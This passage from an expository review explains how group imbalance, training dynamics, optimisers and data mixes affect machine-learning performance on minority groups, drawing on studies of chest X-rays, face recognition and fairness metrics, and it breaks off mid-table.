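In an influential early study, *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of increasing size on CelebA and Waterbirds, giving every cell the same total weight in the loss. As the models grew, average error fell but error on the worst cell rose. Worst-cell error on CelebA rose from 25.6% in the smallest network to over 60% in networks large enough to fit all the training data. On Waterbirds, it was 26.6% for the best small model and 42.4% for the best model that fitted all the training data.

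Their explanation is that a large model can memorise whatever its general rule gets wrong, and training favours rules that leave less to memorise. In their simulation, the label matched an easily detected attribute in 2,700 of the 3,000 training examples and did not match it in the other 300. The core features were so noisy that even the best rule based on them would misclassify about 16% of examples, or nearly 480. Relying on the attribute left only 300 to memorise. The large models relied on the attribute and failed on new examples in which it did not match the label.

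A mathematical analysis of a simpler linear model supports this account. Training converges to the solution with the smallest weights among those that fit the training data, and memorising more examples requires larger weights. The analysis also explains why giving minority examples more weight did not help. Once a logistic regression can separate all the training examples, unregularised training converges to the same boundary however the examples are weighted.

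The harm came from a spurious correlation, so it is weak evidence about groups that are simply rare. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious features with noise, or made the matching and mismatching examples equally common, a large model had the lowest worst-group error. Discarding data until all groups were the same size had a similar effect. On CelebA this left only 3.4% of the training images, but a large network trained on them had a worst-group error of just 15.1%.

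Later studies found little sign that larger models harm minority groups under ordinary training. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) varied the width and depth of image and language models trained without group labels. Increasing model size never hurt worst-group performance, and larger pretrained models did consistently better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. This is consistent with the 2020 results, which came from reweighted training. Models trained without weights in that 2020 study had high worst-group error at every size. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) analysed a two-group regression model and concluded that extra parameters generally improve minority performance or leave it stable.

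### How fast a model learns each part of the data

Which group a model favours can also depend on when training stops. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) follows a linear student through training in the Teacher-Mixture model, with both intercepts set to 0. The student learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using each example once to change its weights w slightly and reduce the squared error. The learning rate η sets the step size. Time t is the number of examples seen, divided by d.

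With many features, three kinds of quantity determine the error on each group:

- M = w · u / d, the student's alignment with the shift between the clouds
- R_g = w · w_g / d, its alignment with the rule of group g
- Q = |w|² / d, the squared length of its weights

Let s² = α_A · s_A² + α_B · s_B² be the average variance and U = |u|² / d the squared length of the shift. Averaging the update to M over the data gives

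dM/dt = η · [constant − (U + s²) · M]

M therefore approaches its final value exponentially. The equation for R_g has a similar form, with s² in place of U + s² and an extra term that depends on M. The two timescales are

τ_M = 1 / (η · (U + s²)) and τ_R = 1 / (η · s²)

Gradient descent on the squared error learns faster along directions in which the inputs vary more. The distance between the clouds adds variation only along the shift, so τ_M is always shorter than τ_R. The length Q has a third timescale, about half of τ_R when the learning rate is small.

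In one of the paper's examples, U = 16, s² = 0.1 and η = 0.5, which gives τ_M = 0.12 and τ_R = 20. With 1,000 features, the student would align with the shift after about 120 examples and with the true rule after about 20,000. The groups were equally large and followed the same rule, and the shift alone was enough to classify 90% of examples correctly. The student first relied almost entirely on this spurious feature, then came to rely on the rule instead.

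### Three phases of preference

When the groups also differ in share and variance, the student's preference can change twice. Jain and colleagues give an example with these values, in which the two rules are similar but not identical:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Training share | 75% | 25% |
| Variance | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Positive labels | 67% | 56% |
| Training share × standard deviation | 0.24 | 0.18 |

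Strong label imbalance affects training first. Both groups have mostly positive labels but lie on opposite sides of the origin, so a weight along the shift that predicts "positive" for one group predicts "negative" for the other. Group A is larger and its labels are more one-sided, so the student aligns with the shift in the direction that predicts "positive" for group A.

High variance matters next. If the clouds had the same centre and nearly identical rules, each group's loss would at first fall at a rate roughly proportional to its standard deviation. Group B's standard deviation is 2.2 times group A's, so group B's loss now falls faster and drops below group A's.

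Training share has its main effect late in training. With a small learning rate and no shift, the student ends up better aligned with the rule of whichever group has the larger product of training share and standard deviation. Here that is group A, which overtakes group B again. A larger share does not guarantee this final advantage. If group A had only 60% of the data, its product would be 0.19 and group B's 0.28, so the student would end up better aligned with group B's rule.

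The length of the weights helps explain the last switch. The squared error is lowest when the student's outputs are close to +1 or −1, and compact inputs need longer weights than widely spread ones to produce outputs of that size. For a single group centred at the origin, the best value of Q is 2/(π · s_g²), which is 1.3 for group B's variance and 6.4 for group A's. As the weights grow, group B's loss reaches its minimum and starts to rise while group A's is still falling.

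The groups' losses can cross without their accuracies crossing, because lengthening the weights does not move the boundary between the classes. If there is no shift and the weights start at zero, R_A and R_B stay in a fixed ratio in the equations, so the same group has the higher accuracy throughout training, even if the losses cross. But with a shift, Jain and colleagues saw error rates cross as well, in simulations of networks with a hidden layer.

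Training settings can also change which group has the advantage at the end of training. In one simulation, weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, gave the final advantage to the high-variance group. A large learning rate tended to have the opposite effect because it adds more error to the high-variance group.

### Tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA

Jain and colleagues tested the predictions on three image datasets:

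| Dataset | Groups | Task | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | digits 0–4 and digits 5–9 | detect whether a digit is rotated | one or two switches, depending on label balance |
| CIFAR-10 | two sets of four classes | assign each class to one of two labels | brighter group favoured first, larger group later |
| CelebA | people with and without a facial attribute | predict another attribute | a switch for some pairs of attributes |

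For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the researchers used a small network with one hidden layer, and image brightness stood in for group variance. In one MNIST experiment, a group with 10% of the data had pixel values scaled to five times the other group's. The network was biased towards the small, bright group early in training and towards the large, dim one later. When the researchers rotated 30% of one group and 70% of the other, so that each group's labels were unbalanced, the bias switched a second time.

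On CIFAR-10, a dimmer group needed more than half of the data to reach the same final loss as a brighter one. Changing each group's share of the data had almost no effect on the loss curves until near the end of training, as the theory predicts.

The CelebA experiment, which trained only a new final layer on a pretrained network, is closer to practice. The favoured group changed during training when, for example, the network had to recognise eyeglasses in people with and without bags under their eyes. But Jain and colleagues chose to show pairs where a switch occurred and report that several others had none, so the experiment shows that switches happen on ordinary photographs but not how common they are. When a switch happens, a method that uses early mistakes to identify a disadvantaged group could pick the wrong one.

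The exact results in this line of work depend on strong simplifications, namely linear models, Gaussian data and, in the main calculations, two groups. Subramonian and colleagues say that their method extends to more groups, but acknowledge that random projections often cannot reproduce even a single unit of a standard nonlinear network. The theories identify ways a gap can arise, but they cannot predict its size for a particular archive of X-rays, where features are correlated and a group may contain several distinct kinds of patient.

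### Why a rare class can get worse at first

According to Jain and colleagues, researchers have long known that networks trained on imbalanced classes learn the rare ones more slowly, and that error on those classes may even rise at the start of training. This early loss of accuracy is sometimes called the minority initial drop.

A simple case shows how it happens. Suppose 10% of patients are ill and an untrained model gives everyone a 50% probability of illness. Its cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true label, is 0.69 for every patient. One of the easiest things to learn is how common the disease is. A model that has learned only this gives everyone a 10% probability, with these results:

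| | Untrained model | Model that knows only the class frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on healthy patients | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Loss on ill patients | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Average loss | 0.69 | 0.33 |

The average loss has halved, but the loss on ill patients has more than tripled, which will fall again only when the model learns to recognise the disease. A rare attribute does not cause this problem if half of each group is ill, because predicting the overall frequency then favours neither group.

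### Optimisers and the neglected minority

The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates, partly determines how long a minority's loss stays high. Plain SGD takes steps proportional to the gradient, so it moves slowly when the remaining gradient is small. AdamW, a standard choice for language models, rescales the step for each parameter, and the newer Muon rescales the update for a whole weight matrix.

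*On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, from October 2026, analyses simplified versions of these methods. It splits the training loss into a majority part and an unknown minority part, and bounds the size of the minority's gradient with a number ψ, which is generally smaller for smaller groups. As long as the total gradient exceeds this bound, a small gradient step cannot raise the minority's loss, whichever examples form the minority. The paper calculates how long this majority-dominated phase can last.

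For gradient descent, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. During the majority-dominated phase that length is at least ψ · D, where D is a constant, so the phase can last no longer than

(starting loss − lowest possible loss) / (ψ² · D²)

Sign descent, the simplified version of AdamW, moves every parameter at the same speed whatever the size of its gradient. The loss then falls at a rate that depends on ψ instead of ψ², which gives a milder bound:

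| Simplified method | Practical counterpart | Bound on the time | If ψ is ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | SGD | proportional to 1/ψ² | 100 times longer |
| Sign descent | AdamW | proportional to 1/ψ | 10 times longer |
| Spectral descent | Muon | proportional to 1/ψ | 10 times longer |
| Newton's method | too costly for large models | grows with log(1/ψ) | longer by a fixed amount |

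(The last column treats everything except ψ as fixed.)

These are upper limits, so they do not prove that sign descent is faster on any given problem. When the phase ends, the updates could favour some possible minority at the majority's expense, but the model may not have started to learn the actual minority. In linear regressions on two real datasets, the ratio of gradient descent's time to sign descent's time grew as ψ shrank, in proportion to ψ^(−0.90) on one dataset and only ψ^(−0.37) on the other.

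Experiments with the practical methods point the same way. One used Covertype, a forest dataset, with balanced labels for lodgepole pine and all other trees, so that aspens were a hidden 1.6% minority inside the "other" class. Another made cars rare among the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy during early training:

| | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype: aspens | 51.4% | 63.9% | not reported |
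| Covertype: majority | 88.3% | 91.0% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10: cars | 86.0% | 91.8% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10: majority | 92.9% | 95.5% | 98.4% |

AdamW improved accuracy for both groups, but more for the minority. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over the first 30 iterations, and accuracy on both groups reached 99% after iteration 40. AdamW's advantage on CIFAR-10 was therefore faster learning, which matters most when training stops before the minority has caught up.

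The same study trained a small GPT-2 language model from scratch and tracked its loss on the rarest 5% of tokens (the words and word fragments it predicts). With AdamW and Muon, this loss rose sharply at first and then fell. With SGD, it rose throughout the experiment, even though the loss on common tokens fell steadily.

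## Experiments that vary a group's share of the training data

The direct way to test whether a group's share matters is to train the same model on several mixes of the groups and measure its accuracy on each group separately. The total number of examples has to stay fixed, because otherwise a change in accuracy could come from the amount of data instead of the mix. In one experiment, *FairTalking-Bench* (2026), which introduces a collection of videos for testing deepfake detectors, compared a balanced training set of 4,743 videos with unbalanced sets, some as small as 945. The paper acknowledges that this comparison does not isolate the effect of demographic imbalance.

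When the size of the training set is fixed, each added X-ray of a woman replaces one of a man. If accuracy on women doesn't rise, the added images may still have helped the classifier read women's X-rays, but no more than the men's images they replaced.

### Sex balance in chest X-rays

The classic positive result comes from Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained a neural network to detect 14 chest diseases in X-rays from the NIH archive, which has 112,120 images of 30,805 patients. Women supplied 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. The male and female sets had the same number of cases of each disease, so changing the share of women did not change the class balance. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data and measured the classifier's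 AUROC separately for men and women.

Models trained on only one sex did consistently worse on the other. When a sex made up 25% of the training data, average performance on that sex across all the diseases was still significantly lower than with a balanced training set. Raising a sex's share from 50% to 100% did not significantly improve performance on that sex. The same tendency appeared with two other network designs and in CheXpert, another large X-ray archive. Larrazabal and colleagues plot the scores and report significance levels but give no overall figure for the loss, so their study is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

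Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, sampled the same two archives differently. Some NIH patients have one X-ray and others have as many as 184, so a few people can dominate the training data. Weng and colleagues kept one image per patient, preferring images that showed disease. For each disease, they trained separate classifiers on data with 0%, 50% or 100% women.

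In these experiments, each sex's share of the training data affected performance, strongly for some diseases, but did not fully explain the gaps between the sexes. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the NIH classifier did better on men even when all its training images showed women. On CheXpert, the pattern was reversed.

One possible explanation for the gap was that breast tissue can hide part of the lungs, which makes women's X-rays harder for human radiologists to read as well, according to *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024). Weng and colleagues tested this by cropping out the lower two fifths of every image. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. They also tested pneumothorax classifiers trained on one archive with images from the other. Large gaps appeared only on the NIH test images, whichever archive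 the classifier was trained on. This suggests that the gap comes at least partly from the test images or their labels, in which case changing the training mix cannot remove it.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Larrazabal and colleagues show that a classifier's performance on a group can depend on the group's share of the training data, while Weng and colleagues show that balancing the shares may not make performance equal across groups.

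### When the other group's images work better

A model can even perform better on a group when that group is absent from its training data. In *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024) studied a related task, outlining organs in CT scans. They trained models on equally large sets of only men or only women and scored them by the overlap between the predicted and true outlines.

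In the TotalSegmentator dataset, the score for men's kidneys was about 6% lower when the model was trained only on women. In the AMOS dataset, the score for women's left kidneys was 1.25% higher when the model was trained only on men. The score for the left kidneys of patients under 50 was also higher when the model was trained only on patients over 70.

Čevora and colleagues suggest that the variety of the training images matters more than the patients' sex. In TotalSegmentator, the standard deviation of kidney volume was 80 ml among the men and 69 ml among the women, so the men's scans may have covered most of the women's range, while the women's scans covered less of the men's. Group variance was similarly important in the Teacher-Mixture model. The evidence from the scans is only a correlation, and it was clearer in TotalSegmentator than in AMOS. The study also compared only all-male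 and all-female training sets, so it can't show the effect of including a small share of women.

### Balanced faces, unequal accuracy

Face-recognition systems, which decide whether two photographs show the same person, are usually less accurate for women than for men. A common explanation is a shortage of women in the training data. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, tested this explanation with five training sets that had different proportions of women and men but the same number of people and images. They repeated the test with two photograph collections, three loss functions and four test sets, for a total of 24 comparisons.

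The table shows their most accurate combination of collection and loss function on one test set, the white people in the MORPH collection. Each figure is the percentage of same-person pairs the system recognises when it wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of different people.

| Women in training | Men | Women | Men's lead, in points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.50% | 94.94% | 4.56 | 97.22% |
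| 25% | 99.21% | 96.51% | 2.70 | 97.86% |
| 50% | 99.24% | 97.45% | 1.79 | 98.35% |
| 75% | 98.59% | 97.57% | 1.02 | 98.08% |
| 100% | 90.91% | 97.71% | −6.80 | 94.31% |

Accuracy on women rises with their share, as the common explanation predicts, but equal shares still leave men ahead. Men had the higher accuracy in 22 of the 24 comparisons with balanced training data. For the combination in the table, 75% women gave the smallest gap on all four test sets. (The paper's abstract states that the gap is smallest with more men, but its tables and conclusion contradict this for the best model.)

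Including some men in the training data usually improved accuracy on women, which was highest with all-female data in only 6 of the 24 comparisons. Accuracy on men, by contrast, was highest with all-male data in 20 of the 24.

The earlier *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues, 2020) also found that the accuracy gap between women and men persisted after training on balanced data. Photographs of two different women tended to get higher similarity scores than those of two different men, and two photographs of the same woman tended to get lower scores than two of the same man. Both differences make errors more likely for women. They persisted among photographs with neutral expressions, with the head level, and with no hair or hat over the forehead.

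Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, varied the shares of four racial categories. They compared 89 mixes, each with 5,000 people and 18 images per person, and measured bias as the variance of the four accuracies:

| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
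| 25% of each | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 13.5 |
| 30% African, 23.3% of each other category | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 8.2 |

The second mix gives more equal results with the same mean accuracy. But the variance changes erratically between similar mixes. A mix with 83 fewer African people and 84 more Indian people than the second had a variance of 12.2. The experiment shows that equal shares do not guarantee equal accuracy, but it is weak evidence for 30% as a target.

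Gwilliam and colleagues also trained models on a single category. A model trained only on Asian faces was right on 71.8% of Asian pairs, compared with 75.0% for a model trained only on African faces and 76.4% for one trained only on Caucasian faces. This may be partly because Asian and Indian faces, unlike African and Caucasian faces, filled more of the image in the training data than in the test data.

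Leaving a group out of the training data can still greatly reduce accuracy on that group. In *Frequency Matters* (2025), accuracy on African pairs was 92.9% for a model trained on the whole dataset and 80.3% for one trained without African faces, though the total amount of training data also differed. Accuracy became more equal across the four categories only when Caucasian faces were removed, and accuracy on Caucasian pairs then fell sharply.

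### Eleven mixes on four datasets

Alloula and colleagues tried to explain why a group's share matters in some experiments and not in others. They trained a model on a random sample of a dataset, then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on a second sample in which they varied the group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. All 11 mixes were the same size, and they ran each one nine times.

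Their measure of sensitivity is the slope of a straight line through the group's accuracy at each share. With a slope of 0.10, going from none of the fine-tuning data to all of it raises a group's accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples. On the three real datasets, individual groups' slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. The table gives the slope for a selection of attributes, averaged over the two groups that each attribute defines:

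| Dataset and task | Attribute | Accuracy slope |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR: fluid around the lungs | frontal or side view | 0.034 |
| | portable or fixed scanner | 0.026 |
| | age | 0.009 |
| | sex | 0.004 |
| | white or non-white | −0.003 |
| HAM10000: malignant skin lesion | source of the image | 0.129 |
| | place on the body | 0.082 |
| | sex | 0.058 |
| | age | 0.049 |
| CivilComments: toxic comment | mentions sexual orientation | 0.094 |
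| | mentions race | 0.037 |
| | mentions gender | 0.023 |
| | written before or after 2017 | 0.013 |

Splitting the data at random gave slopes between −0.010 and 0.008, so slopes of that size are weak evidence of an effect. Sex made almost no difference on the chest X-rays but a clear difference on the skin images, so an attribute's effect can depend on the dataset.

A straight-line fit can miss a threshold, so Alloula and colleagues also measured the slope of the loss from 0% to 10% and from 90% to 100%. These slopes were about twice as steep on average. This agrees with Larrazabal and colleagues' finding that a small share hurts performance but raising it beyond half adds little.

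In this design, a model trained with a 0% share of a group has still seen that group, because the first round of training included both groups. For the chest X-rays, that round used 33,237 images, about half of them of women. Larrazabal and colleagues started from a network trained on ordinary photographs, so their all-male models had seen no X-rays of women. This may be one reason sex mattered more in their study. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch on each mix, the loss slopes were about ten times steeper than when they retrained only the last layer.

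### Three explanations that do not hold up consistently

Alloula and colleagues checked three common explanations for why some groups benefit from a larger share of the training data. A group might benefit because it was rare in the first round of training, because the initial model was inaccurate on it, or because its labels were split very unevenly between classes.

None of these factors predicted sensitivity on all three real datasets. Patients with support devices, such as tubes or pacemakers, were rare in the first round of MIMIC-CXR training but gained almost nothing from a larger share later. Across groups, the correlation between rarity and sensitivity was weak on MIMIC-CXR and HAM10000 and was not significant on CivilComments.

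The other two explanations, initial accuracy and class imbalance, were closely related to sensitivity on CivilComments, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.95 in absolute value. Initial accuracy had a significant correlation of 0.52 on MIMIC-CXR, but on HAM10000 both correlations were below 0.07. Each factor may therefore matter on some datasets, but a designer could not rely on either for a new one.

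### Separation within a label

Their own explanation, the latent separation hypothesis, is that a group's share of the training data matters when the model represents the two groups differently even among examples with the same label. If the model represents ill patients similarly on both scanners, and healthy patients similarly on both, it can learn to classify images from one scanner by training on images from the other.

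To measure the difference, let z be the representation of an image, the list of features that the last layer reads. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of outcomes. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose that, for each label, the distance between the two groups' distributions of z is at most ε. Alloula and colleagues prove that, for two classifiers trained on different mixes,

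change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

where both changes are absolute values. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy differs by 0.01, no group's accuracy can change by more than 0.05.

The theorem assumes that both classifiers use the same fixed representation and differ only in their last layer. That layer divides the possible values of z into a region it labels "ill" and one it labels "healthy". The fraction of a group's ill patients in the "ill" region can differ by at most ε from the fraction among all ill patients. The same is true of the healthy patients. Each classifier can contribute a discrepancy of up to ε, so together they can contribute up to 2ε.

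The earlier scanner example shows how loose the bound can be. If both scanners give identical readings for the same kind of patient, ε is 0, and the best threshold is the same for every mix. If the portable scanner adds 1 to each reading, ε is 0.38. Raising the portable share of the training data from 0% to 100% then moves the threshold from 0 to 1 and raises accuracy on the portable group from 73.9% to 84.1%. On a test set with equal numbers from each scanner, overall accuracy stays the same, so the bound allows the portable group's accuracy to change by up to 77 points, though it changes by only 10. Low separation therefore guarantees that the share has little effect, but the effect isn't necessarily large when separation is high.

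In practice, Alloula and colleagues estimate the distance for each feature separately and average the results. Two groups can match on every feature and still differ in how the features combine, so this average may be smaller than the ε in the theorem. It is better used as an indicator of how separated the groups are than as a value for ε in the bound.

### Colour and digit size

In a controlled test, Alloula and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained a small network to classify them as odd or even. Colour is irrelevant to this task, so training on green 4s helps the network classify red 4s. Digit identity matters, because training on 4s does little to help it classify 8s.

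The measured distance between low digits (under 5) and high digits was 0.17, about twice the distance between red and green digits. The red-green distance was close to that of a random split. The hypothesis therefore predicts that the share of low digits, but not the share of red digits, will matter.

Accuracy on low or high digits dropped sharply as their share of the fine-tuning data fell, while accuracy on each colour stayed roughly constant. All these groups had the same initial share, initial accuracy and label frequencies, so none of the three common explanations could have predicted the difference.

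### Tests on real data

On the real datasets, groups with greater separation were generally more sensitive to their share of the training data. This correlation appeared whether the researchers retrained only the last layer, fine-tuned the whole network or trained it from scratch. In the last two settings, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, depending on the dataset and distance measure. Image attributes, such as the X-ray view, usually separated the groups more than demographic attributes did.

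One attribute, place on the body, fits poorly. Lesions on the trunk and lesions on the limbs were about as close together as two random halves of HAM10000, yet the accuracy slope was 0.082. The distance estimates on this dataset are unreliable because its smallest group had only 60 test images.

A correlation does not show that separation causes sensitivity, so Alloula and colleagues tried to reduce the separation directly. They added a penalty to the first round of training on MIMIC-CXR that pulled the groups' average representations together within each label. The results cover five attributes that had high separation:

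| | Separation | Overall accuracy | Accuracy slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.995 | 79.4% | 0.010 |
| With the penalty | 0.87 | 73.7% | 0.000 |

Sensitivity disappeared, as the hypothesis predicts, but it was small to begin with, and overall accuracy fell by nearly 6 points. The penalty may have removed information that the model needed, and a model without that information might respond less to any change in its training data. The theorem does not explain the result either, because with a separation of 0.87 it is consistent with any change in accuracy. Alloula and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

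They also tested whether the hypothesis could guide data collection. CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2 are large radiology models that hospitals could adapt to a particular task, and each was trained on more than a million images. Both models separated X-rays most by imaging attributes, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. As predicted, balancing the fine-tuning data by view or procedure raised average group accuracy by about 2 to 3 points, but balancing it by sex or race had little effect. A hospital with a limited budget could therefore first measure how strongly a model separates X-rays by each attribute, then spend its money on balancing the data for the attributes with the greatest separation.

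Alloula and colleagues acknowledge that many of the effects are modest, particularly when only the last layer changes. In that setting, which is the one their theorem covers, no attribute had an accuracy slope above 0.020. Their experiments also cover only tasks with two labels and attributes with two values. A low slope for "white or non-white" means that this coarse division made little difference, but smaller ethnic groups within it could still be sensitive to their share. They warn that others could misuse the results to justify not collecting data from marginalised groups.

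### Unequal difficulty

Equal shares may also be a poor choice if the task is harder for one group. Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, simulated men and women, with an equal number of healthy and ill people. They made the task harder for women by flipping up to half of the women's training labels, and varied women's share of the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

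When no labels were flipped, equal shares of men and women gave the smallest gap between the sexes. As the number of wrong labels grew, the best training set contained a larger share of women, and the mix with the smallest gap also had the highest overall accuracy. When several networks' predictions were combined and 25% of the women's labels were wrong, the gap was 1.3 points smaller with a balanced training set than with one that had more women. When 40% were wrong, the gap was 10.6 points smaller with the set that had more women. A second simulation, in which the two sexes needed different decision boundaries, showed a similar tendency.

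Whether a group that is harder to classify needs more data depends on why it is harder. Extra data can compensate for random label errors, which tend to cancel out over many examples, but not for blurry images like those in the earlier scanner example. This may be why Alloula and colleagues found that several groups with low initial accuracy gained almost nothing from a larger share of the training data.

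In real data, the reason one group is harder to classify is usually unknown. Claucich and colleagues define the harder group as the one with lower accuracy after balanced training, a definition that doesn't distinguish noisy labels from blurry images. On CheXpert, where the task was to detect cloudy areas in the lungs, balanced training left only a small gap between the sexes, and a 40:60 mix left a smaller one.

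### Which examples to add

Pan and colleagues ask how a designer should change the existing mix of groups in the training data, since equal shares are not the only good choice. They consider two labels and two attribute values, and score each classifier by its adjusted accuracy, which is its average accuracy across the four combinations of label and attribute value.

In Pan and colleagues' theoretical model, one set of features indicates the label and another indicates the attribute. Both follow normal distributions and are equally easy to detect. If all four combinations of label and attribute are equally common in the training data, the best classifier ignores the attribute and has an adjusted accuracy of Φ(√2) = 0.921. No other mix can do better in this model, because the test data are balanced too. But when Pan and colleagues calculated the accuracy for a wide range of mixes, every mix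 in the top tenth reached at least 0.918.

Some very uneven mixes do not reduce accuracy. In the attribute-imbalance column of the X-ray table, the labels are balanced and unrelated to the scanner, so the best classifier ignores the scanner and its adjusted accuracy is again 0.921. Balancing the scanners would not improve accuracy in this model.

Pan and colleagues trained models on 343 mixes of each of four datasets: CelebA, CivilComments, and artificial versions of Waterbirds and UrbanCars, which place objects on chosen backgrounds. Many unbalanced mixes performed about as well as the balanced one, and some performed better. With so many mixes, a few would probably do better by chance, so the results that were close to the balanced mix are more convincing than those that seemed to beat it.

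To choose which examples to add, Pan and colleagues calculate the gradient of adjusted accuracy, which is the change in the mix that raises it fastest. From many starting mixes, this direction is close to the direct path to equally sized cells. The two directions differ most when almost all the examples have the same label. In experiments from three starting mixes where they differed, following the gradient improved accuracy faster than moving towards balance on all four datasets. Pan and colleagues chose these mixes because the predicted difference was large, so the typical advantage is probably smaller.

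The gradient can also set the target for resampling. In one test on artificial Waterbirds images, repeating examples until the cells were equal raised adjusted accuracy only from 0.766 to 0.768. Repeating them to match the mix derived from the gradient raised it to 0.821, and raised worst-group accuracy from 0.376 to 0.541. A similar comparison for discarding examples is unreliable, because the paper reports a worst-group accuracy of 0.837 and an adjusted accuracy of 0.777, and the lowest of the four group accuracies cannot be higher than their average.

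The calculation requires an estimate of how easily the model can detect the label and the attribute. If that estimate is poor, Pan and colleagues suggest using only the sign of each part of the gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower a proportion but not by how much. The theory also assumes that the classifier is the best possible one for its training mix, so it leaves out the error from having few examples of a group. Rolf and colleagues' scaling law includes that error, and it can predict a benefit from adding portable images even where Pan and colleagues' gradient is zero.

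## Measuring differences in performance between groups

Suppose the hospital tests two classifiers on the same 1,000 chest X-rays, 800 of men and 200 of women. Half the patients of each sex are ill. Each classifier flags the patients it predicts are ill and clears the rest.

| | Ill and flagged (true positive) | Ill but cleared (false negative) | Healthy but flagged (false positive) | Healthy and cleared (true negative) |
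|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1: men | 368 | 32 | 32 | 368 |
| Classifier 1: women | 60 | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| Classifier 2: men | 352 | 48 | 56 | 344 |
| Classifier 2: women | 80 | 20 | 34 | 66 |

Both classifiers do worse on women, but they make different mistakes. Classifier 1 misses 40 of the 100 ill women and raises 10 false alarms among the healthy women. Classifier 2 misses 20 ill women but raises 34 false alarms.

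### The same counts, different rankings

| Measure | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 88.6% | 84.2% | 1 |
| Accuracy for men and for women | 92%, 75% | 87%, 73% | 1 |
| Accuracy gap, in points | 17 | 14 | 2 |
| Accuracy ratio, women to men | 0.82 | 0.84 | 2 |
| Worst-group accuracy over attribute groups | 75% | 73% | 1 |
| Worst-group accuracy over cells | 60% | 66% | 2 |
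| Adjusted accuracy | 83.5% | 80.0% | 1 |
| Gap in true-positive rate, in points | 32 | 8 | 2 |
| Gap in false-positive rate, in points | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| Precision for men and for women | 92%, 86% | 86%, 70% | 1 |

Men make up 80% of the test set, so they carry 80% of the weight in overall accuracy, while adjusted accuracy weights the four cells equally. The ranking of the classifiers by worst-group accuracy reverses when the groups are the four cells instead of the two sexes.

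Classifier 2 scores better on both the accuracy gap and the accuracy ratio, although it is less accurate for both sexes. Diana and colleagues identified this problem with requiring equal error rates.

Some studies call the accuracy ratio "disparate impact", but that term more often means the ratio of the rates at which two groups receive a positive prediction. Classifier 1 gives a positive prediction to 35% of women and 50% of men, a ratio of 0.70. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues apply a threshold of 0.8 to the accuracy ratio. Classifier 1's accuracy ratio meets that threshold, but its ratio of positive prediction rates does not.

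A classifier satisfies equalised odds if its true-positive and false-positive rates are the same in every group. Exact equality is hard to verify, so Chen, Johansson and Sontag measure how much each rate differs between groups. Classifier 1 has almost no gap in false-positive rates but a large gap in true-positive rates. Classifier 2 has a larger gap in false-positive rates than Classifier 1.

Precision is the fraction of flagged patients who are ill. Calibration is a similar check on a model's probabilities. For example, 14% of the patients given a 14% probability of illness should be ill. If Classifier 1 gave every flagged patient a probability of 91% and every cleared patient 14%, it would be well calibrated over the whole test set. But 31% of the women it clears are ill, compared with 8% of the men, so 14% is much too low for women.

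### Rare classes and rare attributes in the results

Recall, the fraction of a class that the classifier labels correctly, shows when a classifier performs poorly on a rare class. A program that labels every patient "healthy" has 0% recall for ill patients, and its balanced accuracy, the average of the class recalls, is only 50%.

Neither measure reveals poor performance on a rare attribute group. Classifier 1 correctly identifies 85.6% of ill patients and 91.6% of healthy ones, so its balanced accuracy is 88.6%, the same as its overall accuracy. The hospital can see that the classifier is less accurate for women only by splitting the results by sex. It also needs to split them by label, because the 75% accuracy for women averages a recall of 60% for the ill and 90% for the healthy.

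### When worst-group accuracy rises and precision falls

Moving from Classifier 1 to Classifier 2 raises the worst cell's accuracy from 60% to 66% but lowers the worst-class precision (the lower of the precisions for "ill" and "healthy" predictions) from 86.4% to 82.8%. Yang and colleagues also found that higher worst-group accuracy went with lower worst-class precision across the models they trained on representative datasets. They report a similar conflict between worst-group accuracy and calibration, and describe the trade-off as fundamental.

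The detailed results suggest that the outcome depends on the dataset. The table compares ordinary training with worst-group training when attribute labels are available. Calibration error is the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

| | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-class precision | Calibration error |
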